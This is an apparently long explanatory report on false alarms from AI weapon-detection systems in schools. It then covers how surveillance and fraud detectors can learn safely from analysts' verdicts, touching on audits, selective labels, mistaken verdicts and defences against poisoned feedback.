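### The clarinet at Lawton Chiles Middle School

The Florida alarm did follow the official route. ZeroEyes' software flagged a student carrying a clarinet at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, and the school went into a "code red" lockdown. In *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*, Jacobs explains that the company's analysts are supposed to confirm each detection before notifying anyone, and concludes that this check apparently failed.

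The principal afterwards asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon at school. This suggests that the student was holding the clarinet like a gun, which would have made the image harder to judge. The analysts also saw only images that the software had already flagged as guns, which invites automation bias. And a vendor's analyst has good reason to confirm a doubtful image, since a missed shooting would be far worse for the company than a needless lockdown.

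Omnilert's monitoring team made the same kind of mistake at Kenwood. A spokesperson said the team verified the image because it closely resembled someone holding a gun, and that it still looked that way to most people. Police showed the picture to Allen, who said it looked like a bag of crisps. The district's reviewers evidently agreed with him. They had the image, a short video and the camera's location, and rejected the alert in about two minutes.

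The Kenwood case therefore supports a second review by people who know the school. Someone at Lawton Chiles in Florida could perhaps have recognised the student or the instrument from a few seconds of video. Better communication with the police would have prevented the armed response at Kenwood, but it would not have helped at Lawton Chiles, because the reviewers there had not reached the correct verdict.

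### Why the software reported a gun

Both systems reported a gun rather than an unfamiliar object. If their training data didn't include crisp bags and clarinets held in those positions, each system raised a false alarm and also failed to flag something unfamiliar, as the Soviet satellite system did when it reported sunlight as missiles.

The Inspector General's report attributes the Kenwood alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an item that extended slightly beyond his fingers near his hip or pocket. Omnilert had also blamed the lighting and the colours of the bag. A model trained on pictures of people holding guns may rely on the shape of the hand as well as the weapon. It could then give a high gun score to almost any small object held that way.

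Outsiders can't confirm that the inputs were unfamiliar without seeing the companies' training data. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* quotes Omnilert's claim that its software distinguishes guns from phones, hand tools and common office objects, so the company has presumably tested it on some harmless items. If its training pictures included crisp bags held like guns, the alert was an ordinary classification error.

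An alert's label affects how a reviewer checks it. An alert labeled "gun" calls for a yes-or-no answer, and a reviewer with a blurry picture may feel safer answering yes. An alert labeled "unfamiliar object, held like a gun" would prompt the reviewer to work out what the object was. But adding a familiarity score might not have produced such an alert, because these images would probably have been near-OOD, meaning they differed only slightly from the training data.

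The 90% confidence alleged in the lawsuit may only measure how strongly the software matched the image to a gun. It is probably not a calibrated probability, since the Inspector General found that fewer than 1% of the district's thousands of alerts had required a call to the police. Anyone who read it as the chance that Allen was armed would have been badly misled.

### How many alerts are false?

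The students' lawyer says Baltimore County has 12 false positives a day. With the 9,500 cameras in the Inspector General's report, that would be about one per camera every two years. If the software checked only one frame a second from each camera, it would examine 821 million frames a day and raise a false alarm on about one in 68 million. Most alerts can still be false at that rate, because visible guns appear in an even smaller share of frames.

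Twelve alerts a day would not overload staff, since reviewing them at two minutes each would take 24 minutes. A security operations centre has a far larger load. Without review, the alerts would send police to the county's schools more than 2,000 times in a 180-day school year.

An alert that needs no police response is not always a software mistake. If a camera spots a realistic toy gun or a police officer's pistol, the alert is a benign positive rather than a false positive. Several news reports nonetheless present the Inspector General's figure as a finding that more than 99% of alerts were false positives. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* attributes that version to the lawsuit.

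The same distinction may explain why Stoddard said Charles County has had no false positives. He also described sending principals pictures of students the system had flagged, and contacting parents if the children had been playing with toy weapons. Another district might count those cases as false alarms.

Police are also sometimes called when there is no gun. A few weeks after the Kenwood incident, an Omnilert alert brought officers to Parkville High School in the same county. WMAR-2 News' *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school* reports that students had to relocate during the search and that police found no weapon. The share of alerts that involved a real threat could therefore be well below 1%.

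### The gun the cameras did not see

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student at Antioch High School in Nashville fired ten shots in the cafeteria within 17 seconds. He killed a 16-year-old student, wounded another and then killed himself. The school's Omnilert system was running but raised no alert.

Omnilert says the gun was never visible to a camera running its software. Its chief executive said that this was "not a case of the firearm not being recognized by the system". If so, changing the threshold or adding reviewers would have made no difference. The company has since advised schools to enable detection on every eligible camera where feasible. That would reduce gaps in coverage but would not reveal a gun in a bag or under a coat.

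A survivor has sued Omnilert and the company that installed the system. Landymore's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble* reports that the suit alleges Omnilert knew or should have known about significant limits on what its product could detect, yet advertised "unparalleled reliability" and the ability to detect a weapon before anyone fires it. So the dispute is largely about whether customers understood that the system detects only visible guns. The Nashville district approved a $1 million contract in 2023.

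### Scanners that look for hidden weapons

Walk-through scanners can find weapons that cameras cannot see, but they may stop far more harmless students. Baltimore City, a separate district from Baltimore County, uses Evolv scanners in 27 high schools. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports that about 30% of the 14,000 entries each morning trigger an alert, nearly always because of items such as laptops, cans and drink containers.

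That is 4,200 alerts a morning, or about 156 per school. If each bag check took 30 seconds, each school would need about 78 minutes of staff time before lessons. The scanners found no weapons in one full school year and, by the time of the report, a single BB gun in the next. Results like these can cause alert fatigue, but each false alarm does much less harm than the one at Kenwood because it normally leads to a bag check rather than an armed response.

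The scanners may have found so few weapons because they deterred students from bringing them, as a district official suggested. They may also have missed weapons, or students may never have brought many. In 2022, a student in Utica, New York, carried a hunting knife past Evolv scanners in his backpack and later stabbed a classmate. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, cited the case when it accused Evolv of deceptive advertising. A 2024 settlement barred the company from making unsupported claims. The scanners do catch some weapons. In January 2025, they led to the arrest of a student with a loaded gun in his backpack.

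Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania tried a different method and switched it off in 2026. The system, made by CurvePoint, measures how people and the things they carry disturb Wi-Fi signals near the entrance. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that it had trouble distinguishing weapons from binders, metal water bottles and battery packs. The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, but the superintendent said the system was "not near" that. CurvePoint's chief executive replied that Hempfield was a test site, not an operational deployment, and blamed environmental conditions.

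Even 95% accuracy might not have been good enough. If the system wrongly flagged 5% of harmless entries, a school with 1,500 students would have 75 false alarms every morning. A device that never raised an alarm would also have met that target, so the school needed separate limits on false alarms and missed weapons.

### The case for a fast warning

Omnilert argues that missing a real gun is the worst outcome, so its software should send anything that could be a firearm to trained people. The expected-cost rule supports this as long as a false alarm takes only a couple of minutes of a reviewer's time. But at Kenwood, a false alarm led to guns being pointed at four teenagers. The right threshold for the software therefore depends partly on how reliably the district can stop an alarm after someone has rejected it.

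Speed matters because a shooting can be over in seconds. When Baltimore County bought the system, *Baltimore County Public Schools to deploy Omnilert AI active shooter solution* (Security Systems News, 2023) reported the company's promise of a near-instant response at the first sight of a gun. The shooting at Antioch lasted 17 seconds, and a two-minute review would have taken about seven times as long. But the first officer reached Kenwood six minutes after the principal's report, so police would have come too late for a 17-second attack even without a review. An instant warning is most useful inside the school, where staff can lock doors, and its value depends on how long the gun is visible before the first shot.

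David Riedman, who maintains a database of American school shootings, is more sceptical. He says he has never seen a shooting in which the problem was a lack of notification. His point is about whether people learned of an attack at all, so learning of it a few seconds earlier might still help.

Districts and vendors also report successes. A Baltimore County councilman said officials had shown him cases in which information captured by Omnilert helped prevent bad outcomes, but the district's update does not describe them. ZeroEyes says it has identified more than 1,000 guns, a total that includes fake ones. The companies and districts describe the technology as one of several layers of security, a more modest claim than those in some of the advertising.

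### Independent evidence

Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that firearm-detection algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint, but nobody yet knows how well they perform in the real world. Dong co-wrote a 2024 paper in *Security Journal* that stressed how little empirical evidence there is that such systems have prevented shootings in places like schools. Jacobs found few independent evaluations of ZeroEyes and little public accuracy data from the company. The Florida district pays $250,000 for the service but declined to say whether the system had ever stopped a real threat.

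The Inspector General's figure of less than 1% is the most useful independent number from a working school system, but it covers only alerts that the software raised. Neither that figure nor the district's cancellations can be used to estimate how many visible guns the cameras missed, since each cancellation also began with an alert.

Maryland has begun a two-year study of how its middle and high schools can detect weapons and report them quickly to the police. The first phase, described in the Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025), recorded which types of system the schools use. The published reports will omit information about individual schools and districts because state law protects it.

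## How do confirmed cases improve the detector?

At Kenwood High School, reviewers needed about two minutes to establish that the object in Taki Allen's hand was not a gun. The operator can use a verdict like that to change how the detector treats later cases. The simplest change needs only one confirmed case, while others need more than a surveillance team may ever collect.

### Four uses of a verdict

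Suppose an analyst confirms that the unknown program on the accounts computer is a newly installed backup program. The security team could add a rule that closes alerts when this program sends data to the company's backup provider. If the program had been malware, the team could have added a signature, such as a fingerprint of its file. With many such verdicts, the team could move the threshold, retrain the scoring model or teach the classifier a new "outside backup" class.

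| Use of the verdict | What changes | Confirmed cases needed | Time before it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a rule or signature | How the system treats one narrow pattern | One | Minutes to hours |
| Move the threshold | How many inputs go to an expert | Hundreds to tens of thousands of novel ones | At once, when there are enough |
| Retrain the score | Which inputs look unfamiliar | Batches of tens or hundreds | Hours to days, with testing |
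| Create a known class | Which labels the classifier can give | Dozens or more, from varied sources | Days to weeks |

The times, and the number of cases for a new class, are rough estimates that depend on the system.

A rule works fastest but can easily be too broad. After the plasmid case described by Fields, for example, a laboratory could mark every later junction between SARS-CoV-2 and that plasmid as probable contamination. If applied to all samples, the rule would also hide an engineered virus built with the same plasmid. It would be safer to limit the rule to samples from the laboratory that works with both the virus and the plasmid, and to remove it when that work ends.

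*REFINE* (2026) describes a system in which language-model agents revise written triage rules using analysts' verdicts. The revised rules may close more false alarms, but only if they still catch every high-risk alert among the past cases used for the revision. This is a sensible minimum requirement, but meeting it is little evidence that the rules will catch new kinds of threat.

Creating a class changes the familiarity score as well as the label. In the earlier three-label example, the unknown backup program's energy score of 4.0 was below the threshold of 6. If the team adds a fourth class for the program and its logit for this connection is 9, the energy score rises to 9.0 and the connection passes with the correct label. An intruder who imitates the program may now pass too, so the team needs examples from many computers and nights to teach the classifier what the program's traffic looks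 like. *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback* (Bai, 2025) uses samples that people have labelled to train both a classifier and an OOD detector.

### Remembering individual cases

A detector can also learn from a single verdict without a written rule or retraining. *CHILD* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does this for medical images. It stores the features of every image a doctor has reviewed, in one list for familiar conditions and another for novel ones. For each new image, it finds the closest match in each list. It then raises the image's familiarity score if the familiar match is closer and lowers it if the novel match is closer, with a larger change when the match is very close.

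Doctors review at most 5% of the images. The method selects those that score just on the familiar side of its estimated boundary, where the most harmful mistakes are expected. Across four collections of medical images, the average FPR@95 fell from 73% to 60%. It fell from 51% to 22% on slides of colorectal tissue and from 85% to 68% on one set of skin images, but by two points or less on the other two collections.

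The doctors' verdicts mattered more than the choice of images. When doctors reviewed a random 5% of the images, the average was 63%, only slightly worse. When the method used the model's own guesses instead of verdicts, the average rose to 70%. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) analyses another risk of learning from guesses, in which one wrongly stored example makes further wrong ones more likely until the detector fails.

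The experiment used the benchmark's labels in place of doctors' verdicts, so every verdict was correct. Ye and colleagues also offer no guarantee about how many novel images the method will miss.

### Moving the threshold safely

Vishwakarma and colleagues do offer a guarantee. The operator chooses a target, such as missing at most 5% of novel inputs, and the system lowers its threshold only when the verdicts show that this is safe. The procedure works as follows:

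1. The threshold starts so high that every input goes to an expert, who decides whether it is familiar or novel.
2. After each input, the system considers a range of candidate thresholds. For each one, it uses the verdicts so far to estimate the share of novel inputs that would pass as familiar, and adds a safety margin.
3. It adopts the lowest candidate for which the estimate plus the margin is within the target. If there is none, everything continues to go to the expert.
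4. Once the threshold has come down, the expert still reviews every input that the system flags. The expert also reviews a random audit of the rest, in which each unflagged input has a probability *p* of selection.

Without the audit, the expert would see only the novel inputs that the system had flagged, and the estimate would include none of the system's new misses. The audit finds a known fraction, *p*, of those misses, so the system can estimate how many there were by counting each one found as 1/*p* inputs.

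Suppose *p* is 0.2, so the expert audits one unflagged input in five. The system has flagged 190 novel inputs, and the audit has found 2 more. Each of those 2 counts as 5, which gives an estimated 10 misses out of 200 novel inputs, or 5%.

The system keeps the scores of all these inputs, so it can also test thresholds it has not used. If a slightly higher threshold would have flagged one of the two audited inputs, the estimate for that threshold is 5 out of 200, or 2.5%. If a lower threshold would have let through ten of the inputs the system flagged, the estimate is 20 out of 200, or 10%.

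The estimate is noisy because it depends on the few missed inputs that the audit happens to find. If ten novel inputs slipped past, an audit of one in five would find none of them 11% of the time, and the estimated miss rate would be zero. It would find four or more 12% of the time, which would put the estimate at 9.5% or higher. The safety margin protects against underestimates, and it shrinks as verdicts accumulate. The example's 200 novel inputs are too few for a real system. With that many, even the fairly lenient margin that Vishwakarma and colleagues used in their experiments would be about seven percentage points, so a system with a 5% target would still be sending everything to the expert.

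Auditing one input in five is also far too much work for most surveillance. On a network with a million events a day, it would mean nearly 200,000 audits daily. Lowering the audit probability *p* to 0.0001 would reduce that to a manageable 100 or so, but each miss found would count as 10,000. Finding one, alongside 190 flagged novel inputs, would raise the estimated miss rate to 98%. A small audit can show that the detector is missing novel inputs, but it takes a long time to measure what share it misses.

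### Retraining the score as well

No threshold can fully separate familiar and novel inputs whose scores overlap. ASAT, which Yamada and colleagues developed from this procedure, therefore also uses the confirmed novel inputs to learn a better score. It adds a small neural network to the features of an existing image classifier and trains that network to accept as many familiar inputs as possible, with a penalty for accepting novel ones.

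In the main experiments, ASAT retrained its score after every 100 new confirmed novel inputs at first, then after every 500 and finally after every 1,000. It adopted a new score only if that score would accept clearly more of the familiar inputs than the old one. After each change, it recalculated the threshold using the same method.

Yamada and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10. One input in five was novel, the target was to miss at most 5% of novel inputs, and the audit covered one unflagged input in five. A fixed threshold that accepted 95% of familiar inputs missed far more than 5% of the novel ones. Both adaptive methods, ASAT and one that only moves the threshold, stayed below the target. When both started from the energy score, ASAT eventually handled over 40% more familiar inputs automatically than the threshold-only method. ASAT was slower to start because letting the score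 change requires a wider margin and therefore more verdicts.

A further test, on 100,000 artificial scores, shows how much human work this takes. With the same settings, the system sent about the first 2,500 inputs to an expert. By the end it accepted 87% of familiar inputs, close to the theoretical maximum of 89%, but experts had reviewed about 46,000 inputs. Roughly 13,000 of those reviews were audits, judging by how the total changed with *p*. About 20,000 of the inputs were novel and needed a human anyway.

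A stricter target makes the method much slower. With a target of 1% instead of 5%, the system took 66,000 inputs to begin working on its own, and at the end it accepted only half of the familiar inputs.

### When the novel inputs change

In another set of experiments, Yamada and colleagues changed the type of novel picture after 50,000 inputs. Both adaptive methods temporarily missed more than 5% of the novel pictures when digits and textures were replaced with pictures that looked more like the familiar ones, but not when the change went the other way. In a test that switched from pictures of places to CIFAR-100, a collection of pictures of objects in 100 classes, ASAT at first did worse than the method that only adjusts the threshold, because its score had become specialised for detecting the old kind of novelty. It then recovered and accepted more of the familiar inputs.

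The methods recovered faster when they used only the most recent novel inputs and discarded the rest. But using fewer cases means a wider safety margin, so the threshold can't drop as far.

For a surveillance team, a new threat that closely resembles ordinary data is this kind of change. When it arrives, the system is still using a threshold that suited earlier novelties, and the system can correct itself only after audits have found enough of the new ones. That correction will come too late for a threat that does its damage in the first hour.

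Vishwakarma and colleagues also tested a more cautious response. When the verdicts show that the miss rate has almost certainly risen above the target, the system discards its recent cases and sends everything to experts again. This brings the miss rate back within the target, but experts then face their heaviest workload just as a new kind of threat may be spreading. An operator who adopts this response needs a plan for handling that workload, such as reviewing only the most important machines or laboratories in full.

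Changes in the familiar data are less dangerous. If a software update makes ordinary traffic look odd, the system flags more of it and the experts have more to review, but the share of novel inputs it misses stays the same.

### How far the guarantee reaches

ASAT guarantees, with a high probability chosen by the operator, that the share of missed novelties never exceeds the target once automation has begun. The guarantee assumes that the mix of novel inputs stays the same and that the experts are always right. The experiments with changing pictures show that the first assumption is essential. As for the second, if a reviewer recognised only one of the two novel inputs in the earlier audit, the estimate would fall from 5% to 2.6% although nothing had improved.

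The proof also doesn't cover the version of ASAT that Yamada and colleagues tested. It applies to a stricter version, which sets the threshold for each new score using only cases that arrived after the score was trained, and keeps the old score in use until there are enough of those cases. The tested version reused its training cases to set the threshold and adopted new scores immediately. Reusing training cases can make a score look better than it is, because a model usually separates the cases it was trained on more cleanly than new ones.

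The tested version also used a smaller safety margin, with constants tuned by simulation. Yamada and colleagues state both differences and present the results only as practical evidence. The tested version kept to the target while the novel inputs stayed the same, so the proof's conditions may be stricter than necessary. Still, an operator who runs that version cannot rely on the proof's guarantee.

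The margin in the proof shows how much more it demands:

margin = √{ (3c/n) × [2 ln ln(1.5cn) + 2 ln(4UK/δ)] }

Here *n* is the number of confirmed novel inputs, where each one found by audit counts 1/*p* times. *K* is the number of candidate thresholds, *U* is the number of versions of the score, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. The factor *c* is 1 while experts review everything and grows when audits find misses.

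With a 5% target, a 5% chance of failure, 1,000 candidate thresholds and the first version of the score, the margin alone stays above 5% until there are about 32,800 confirmed novel inputs. Even then, the system may only use a threshold that none of them would have passed. Relaxing the target to 10% reduces the number to about 8,100.

Checking one fixed threshold once would take far fewer novel inputs than the proof requires. By the rule of thumb for a run without failures, 60 novel inputs with no misses would be enough to show that the miss rate is probably below 5%. The proof requires more because its guarantee has to hold at every moment and for every candidate threshold. With the tuned margin in ASAT's experiments, the number was between these two, and automation could begin after about 500 novel inputs.

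These numbers count only novel inputs, but experts also have to review every familiar input that arrives in the meantime. The supercomputing centre's nine analysts could complete 720 six-minute reviews a day. At that rate, automation could begin after the following waiting times.

| Share of inputs that are novel | Reviews needed with the proven margin | Time for nine analysts | Reviews needed with the tuned margin | Time for nine analysts |
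|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 164,000 | 7 months | 2,500 | 4 days |
| 1% | 3.3 million | 12 years | 50,000 | 10 weeks |
| 0.1% | 33 million | 125 years | 500,000 | 2 years |

The experiments used the conditions in the first row, which few surveillance systems will ever meet. SecureBio gets about 35 flags a week, so collecting 32,800 would take 18 years, even if every one were novel. The careful version of ASAT would also have to restart its count for each new score, so it could not safely adopt a new score after every 100 novel inputs, as the tested version did.

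A team could apply the method only to its alerts, where novel cases should be more common than in the full data. The guarantee would then not cover novel inputs that the first detector had dismissed.

Even a valid guarantee would limit missed novelties, not missed attacks. An operator who cares mainly about attacks would need a separate target for them, but confirmed attacks are much rarer than confirmed novelties.

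### What retraining can lose

A retrained detector may catch more threats overall but miss some that the old one caught. In *STRAL*, Ndichu and Ozawa (2026) looked for such losses by running an unchanged detector and a retrained one on the same security alerts. When the retraining system detected a change in its own scores, it requested verdicts on some recent alerts, half close to the threshold and half with the highest scores. It updated the model once it had at least 32 new verdicts.

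On the largest of the four streams of alerts, the retrained detector caught 40% of important alerts, up from 36% for the unchanged one. The unchanged detector had caught about 5,800 important alerts. The retrained one missed some 2,300 of those but caught 3,000 others. It also raised two and a half times as many false alarms. "Important" was the dataset's own label, and not all of these alerts were attacks.

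Each update used only the latest batch of verdicts, without the original training data, which may be one reason the model missed so many cases it had previously detected. Mixing old cases into each batch would be an obvious thing to try.

Ndichu and Ozawa also tested a guard that compares every updated model with the current one on past cases. It rejects the update if false alarms increase or detections decrease. On the same stream, the guarded system made the same decisions as the unchanged detector, although it requested 3,550 verdicts, compared with 2,000 without the guard. In a real security centre, analysts would have done all that work without changing the results. The guard was more useful on another stream, where it reduced false alarms from 522 to 471 but also reduced detections by two.

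An overall detection rate does not show this kind of exchange. Before a team deploys a retrained model, it should list the past threats that the old model caught and the new one misses, and have someone review them. Fewer false alarms may justify missing two harmless port scans, but probably not two ransomware attacks.

### Harmless anomalies as training data

Most unfamiliar events turn out to be harmless, and these can be useful for training. A classifier often learns what "harmless" means from common, simple examples, so it misclassifies rare but legitimate activity as an attack. *Sophos AI at Black Hat USA ’25* (Gelman and Bergeron, 2025) describes how the security company Sophos used anomaly detection to find harmless examples missing from the training data.

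The company collects about 50 million different command lines, or typed or automated instructions to a computer, each day. During January 2025, three anomaly detectors picked out the strangest ones, and the researchers removed near-duplicates. OpenAI's o3-mini, a language model, then labelled each remaining command as harmless or malicious. The researchers added the harmless ones to the training data of a separate classifier for malicious commands.

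The researchers tested the classifier on commands that experts had labelled, many from real incidents. The AUROC of the version with the richest original training data rose from 61% to 89%. A version trained on labels from simple rules improved less, from 71% to 77%. With a less resource-intensive process that sampled 4 million commands a day, the rule-trained version did not improve, but the version with the richest data still reached 81%.

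Every version scored above 99% on ordinary commands from the three weeks after the training period, with or without the new examples. A team that had run only this test would have seen almost no benefit from the new examples, because the test contained too few difficult cases.

Sophos also reports that analysts checked a week of the language model's "harmless" labels and found them nearly 100% accurate. But if few of the anomalies were malicious, a labeller could reach that figure by calling everything harmless. Sophos does not report how many malicious commands were labelled harmless, which matters more because each one trains the classifier to ignore an attack.

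The company says the method greatly reduces false alarms, but it published only AUROC figures, which do not show how many false alarms a customer would get at their chosen threshold. The method is still a good idea for any team with many benign positives, because analysts' verdicts, which would otherwise only close cases, become training examples of the activity that confuses the classifier. A familiarity score can keep running alongside the classifier so that the next unknown program still reaches an analyst.

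### Patches for DNA screening

A team can create its own confirmed cases instead of waiting for real threats. Companies that make DNA use software to check customers' orders for sequences of concern. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, October 2025), Wittmann and colleagues reported that this software had missed thousands of variants designed with AI. Three of the four screening providers then deployed patches, but about 3% of the variants most likely to be functional still escaped detection.

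Testing in advance gave the developers thousands of examples of a threat that they might otherwise have met one at a time, or recognised too late. These examples cover only the methods the testers thought of, so the 3% applies to those variants and not to later designs. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) compares screening tools to other software, which needs continual updates as threats change. Providers also have to install each update, and one of the four had not deployed the patch.

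## How can anyone tell whether the system misses new threats?

Wittmann and colleagues could measure what share of AI-designed variants escaped DNA screening because they had designed the variants and knew how many there were. The operator of a working surveillance system does not know how many threats there are. Experts examine what the system flags, so a threat that raises no alert usually leaves no record of the miss.

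### Labels only for what was flagged

Researchers call it the selective-label problem when an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising it for machine learning in 2017, and notes that medical researchers were already writing about a closely related problem, verification bias, in 1983. If only patients who test positive have a definitive examination, every confirmed case will have tested positive, and the test will seem to miss nobody. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses the example of bail, where a court that detains a defendant never learns what that person would have done if released. In surveillance, the missing outcomes are mostly those of events the system dismissed.

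A detector can get worse while its records improve. Suppose a company suffers 100 attacks a month, 60 using malware and 40 using stolen passwords. Analysts complain about false alarms from unusual logins, so the team retrains the detector on their verdicts.

| | Before retraining | After retraining | Can the team see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware attacks flagged | 54 | 57 | Yes |
| Stolen-password attacks flagged | 20 | 0 | Yes |
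| False alarms | 926 | 343 | Yes |
| Share of alerts that were real | 7.4% | 14% | Yes |
| Attacks missed | 26 | 43 | No |

The share of alerts that are real nearly doubles and the analysts have 60% fewer alerts to read, but the detector now misses 43 attacks instead of 26. Anyone who counts alerts by type will notice that the stolen-password cases have stopped, but the count would look the same if intruders had given up using stolen passwords. Testing the new detector on attacks that analysts have confirmed since the update won't reveal the misses either, because all the confirmed attacks came from its own alerts and it will score 100%.

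A random audit of unflagged events would reveal the problem only slowly. If the company records 30 million events a month and each attack is one event, an analyst who audits 3,000 of them every month will find a missed attack about once every 19 years. The company could find missed attacks much more efficiently by keeping the old detector running in the background and auditing the events that only the old one flags. In the example, about 600 events fit that description, including 20 attacks, so a sample of 100 would contain about three attacks.

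### Why checking only the top of the list can mislead

Reviewing only the highest-scoring cases can also leave a detector's mistakes uncorrected. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated an insurer that investigates one claim at a time and updates its model after each result. Each claim had two characteristics that raised the chance of fraud equally, but the model's starting estimates gave one twice the effect of the other.

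In simulations of a simple model, an insurer that always investigated the most suspicious claim chose only claims with both characteristics at their maximum. After 1,000 investigations, it could tell how much the two characteristics contributed together but not how much each contributed, and its estimates settled on wrong values. When the insurer instead picked claims at random, with a higher chance for more suspicious ones, its estimates settled on the true values. Revelas and colleagues have not proved that the random strategy always works, but the result is a good reason for a surveillance team to spend some of its time on lower-ranked alerts.

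### What card-fraud investigators learn, and when

Banks have studied the problem with real data. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes a system modelled on the one used by the researchers' industrial partner. A classifier scores each payment, and investigators phone cardholders to ask whether the riskiest ones were genuine. The bank learns of other frauds only when customers dispute a charge, which can take weeks. After a set period, such as a month, it counts every undisputed payment as genuine.

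The bank therefore has two samples to learn from, with different biases. The investigators' verdicts are recent and somebody has checked them, but they cover only cards the classifier already suspected. The later labels cover nearly all payments, but they are out of date, and a fraud the customer never notices enters the training data as a genuine payment.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained classifiers on each sample separately and on both together, assuming that investigators could check 100 cards a day. These are the results for 54 million online payments from 2014 and 2015, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. AUROC measures how well a classifier ranks frauds above genuine payments.

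| Training data | Share of alerts that were fraud | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators' verdicts | 73% | 87% |
| Later labels | 57% | 94% |
| Both, mixed together | 61% | 91% |
| Both, in separate models whose scores are averaged | 77% | 94% |
| Immediate labels for every payment (impossible in practice) | 63% | 96% |

The classifier trained on verdicts alone did well on the only measure that investigators see day to day, but it was the worst at ranking payments as a whole. A bank that judged it by its alerts would have had no reason to suspect this. Averaging two separate models worked better than training one model on the combined samples, where the verdicts would have had little influence because the later labels far outnumbered them. Even the AUROC figures probably miss some fraud, since the test labels presumably also counted undisputed payments as genuine.

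A standard statistical correction, which gives less weight to the kinds of case that selection has made too common in the sample, made the results worse. When the researchers applied it to the verdicts, the share of alerts that were fraud fell from 73% to 68%. The payments most likely to be fraudulent were also the most likely to be reviewed, so the correction reduced the influence of the cases the classifier needed. Weighting also cannot make up for a kind of event that nobody has reviewed. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, likewise argue that standard corrections often fail under selective labels.

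Automatic blocking removes evidence too. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) points out that a blocked payment remains only suspected fraud, because nobody will ever dispute it. Some companies therefore approve a small percentage of payments whatever their score, which gives them an unbiased sample but lets some fraud through. A school could hardly let suspected guns through for the same purpose. An audit is safer because a reviewer can examine an event without letting a threat proceed.

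Late reports can also make a good detector look bad. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) followed up 20 accounts that were not on the list of known fraudsters at the time of a test. The platform later deactivated all 20, and its case notes pointed to payment fraud. An evaluation on the day of the test would have counted such accounts as false alarms.

*Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on simulated business data, shows that a record of past detections can look reliable but be incomplete. In its simulated delivery company, couriers deactivated by the fraud system were very likely thieves, but the system had also left many thieves active. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used these past decisions as labels to build a classifier, which scored an AUROC of 93% against them. That score measures how well the classifier reproduces the company's decisions, not how well it finds thieves. The instructions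 had recommended those labels, so the test doesn't show that the model would have chosen them unprompted.

### Mistaken verdicts and broad rules

Experts also make mistakes about the cases they do see. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) treats confirmed fraud as certain but a "not fraud" label as no proof of innocence, since the auditors may have missed something or never looked. If *p* is the chance that a case is fraudulent and η is the share of frauds that go unrecorded, then

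P(recorded as fraud) = (1 − η)p

A recorded rate of 3% could mean that 3% of cases are fraudulent and the auditors caught them all, or that 6% are and they caught half. The formula also assumes that η is the same for every case, but experts will probably miss new threats more often than familiar ones.

Mistaken verdicts also distort the false-alarm rate. *FPR Estimation for Fraud Detection in the Presence of Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2023) simulated this by relabelling 30% of frauds as genuine. Suppose a detector checks a million payments, 2,000 of them fraudulent, and catches 80% of the frauds but wrongly flags 0.1% of the genuine ones. It catches 1,600 frauds and raises about 1,000 false alarms. If 30% of the frauds it catches are mislabelled as genuine, another 480 correct alerts will look like false alarms. The team may then raise the alert threshold and miss more fraud.

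Even correct verdicts can lead a team to suppress too much. In the system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, investigators remove rules that produce too many false alerts. Suppose a rule produces 100 alerts a month, each with a 1% chance of being real, and the team drops any rule that goes a month without catching a threat. The rule has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of catching nothing in a given month, so the team has a 99.6% chance of dropping it within a year. After that, the rule produces no alerts that could show the decision was wrong. A team can avoid this by giving each suppression an expiry date and reviewing a small sample of the suppressed alerts in the meantime.

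### When someone corrupts the feedback

People can also corrupt the feedback deliberately, which researchers call poisoning. An outsider might try to teach the system that a certain kind of activity is harmless, and someone with access to the case records could change the verdicts. To the operator, this can look just like ordinary improvement, with fewer alerts and fewer complaints.

The most basic defence is to record who gave each verdict, when, and on what evidence, and which versions of the detector were trained on it. If an analyst's account turns out to be compromised, the team can find every verdict submitted from it. The record can also show that hundreds of "harmless" verdicts all came from one source.

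A second review is most useful for verdicts that would suppress many future alerts. The second reviewer should read the original records rather than the first reviewer's summary, and should not depend on the same source of information.

The team can also wait before it lets new verdicts change the detector. In card fraud, a month's delay would give customers time to contradict a false "genuine" label. When the team compares the new detector with the old one, it needs to use confirmed threats from before the suspect feedback arrived as well as familiar data. Those threats need to be kept where the people who give verdicts cannot alter them. Yamada and colleagues' system, for example, adopts a new score only if it accepts more of the familiar inputs, and a detector that has learned to ignore a threat could easily pass that test.

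Delay is harmful when a verdict confirms a real attack. A team could therefore add new detection rules within hours but require a second review for rules that suppress alerts. An attacker might then use the fast route to flood analysts with false alarms, so the team should limit how many extra alerts a new rule can raise before somebody checks it.

If poisoned feedback still gets through, the team needs an earlier version of the detector that it can restore quickly. Restoring it protects only against future attacks, so the team also needs to run it on the events that arrived while the corrupted detector was running, which may have dismissed the attack that the poisoning was meant to hide.

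### Planting engineered viruses in sewage

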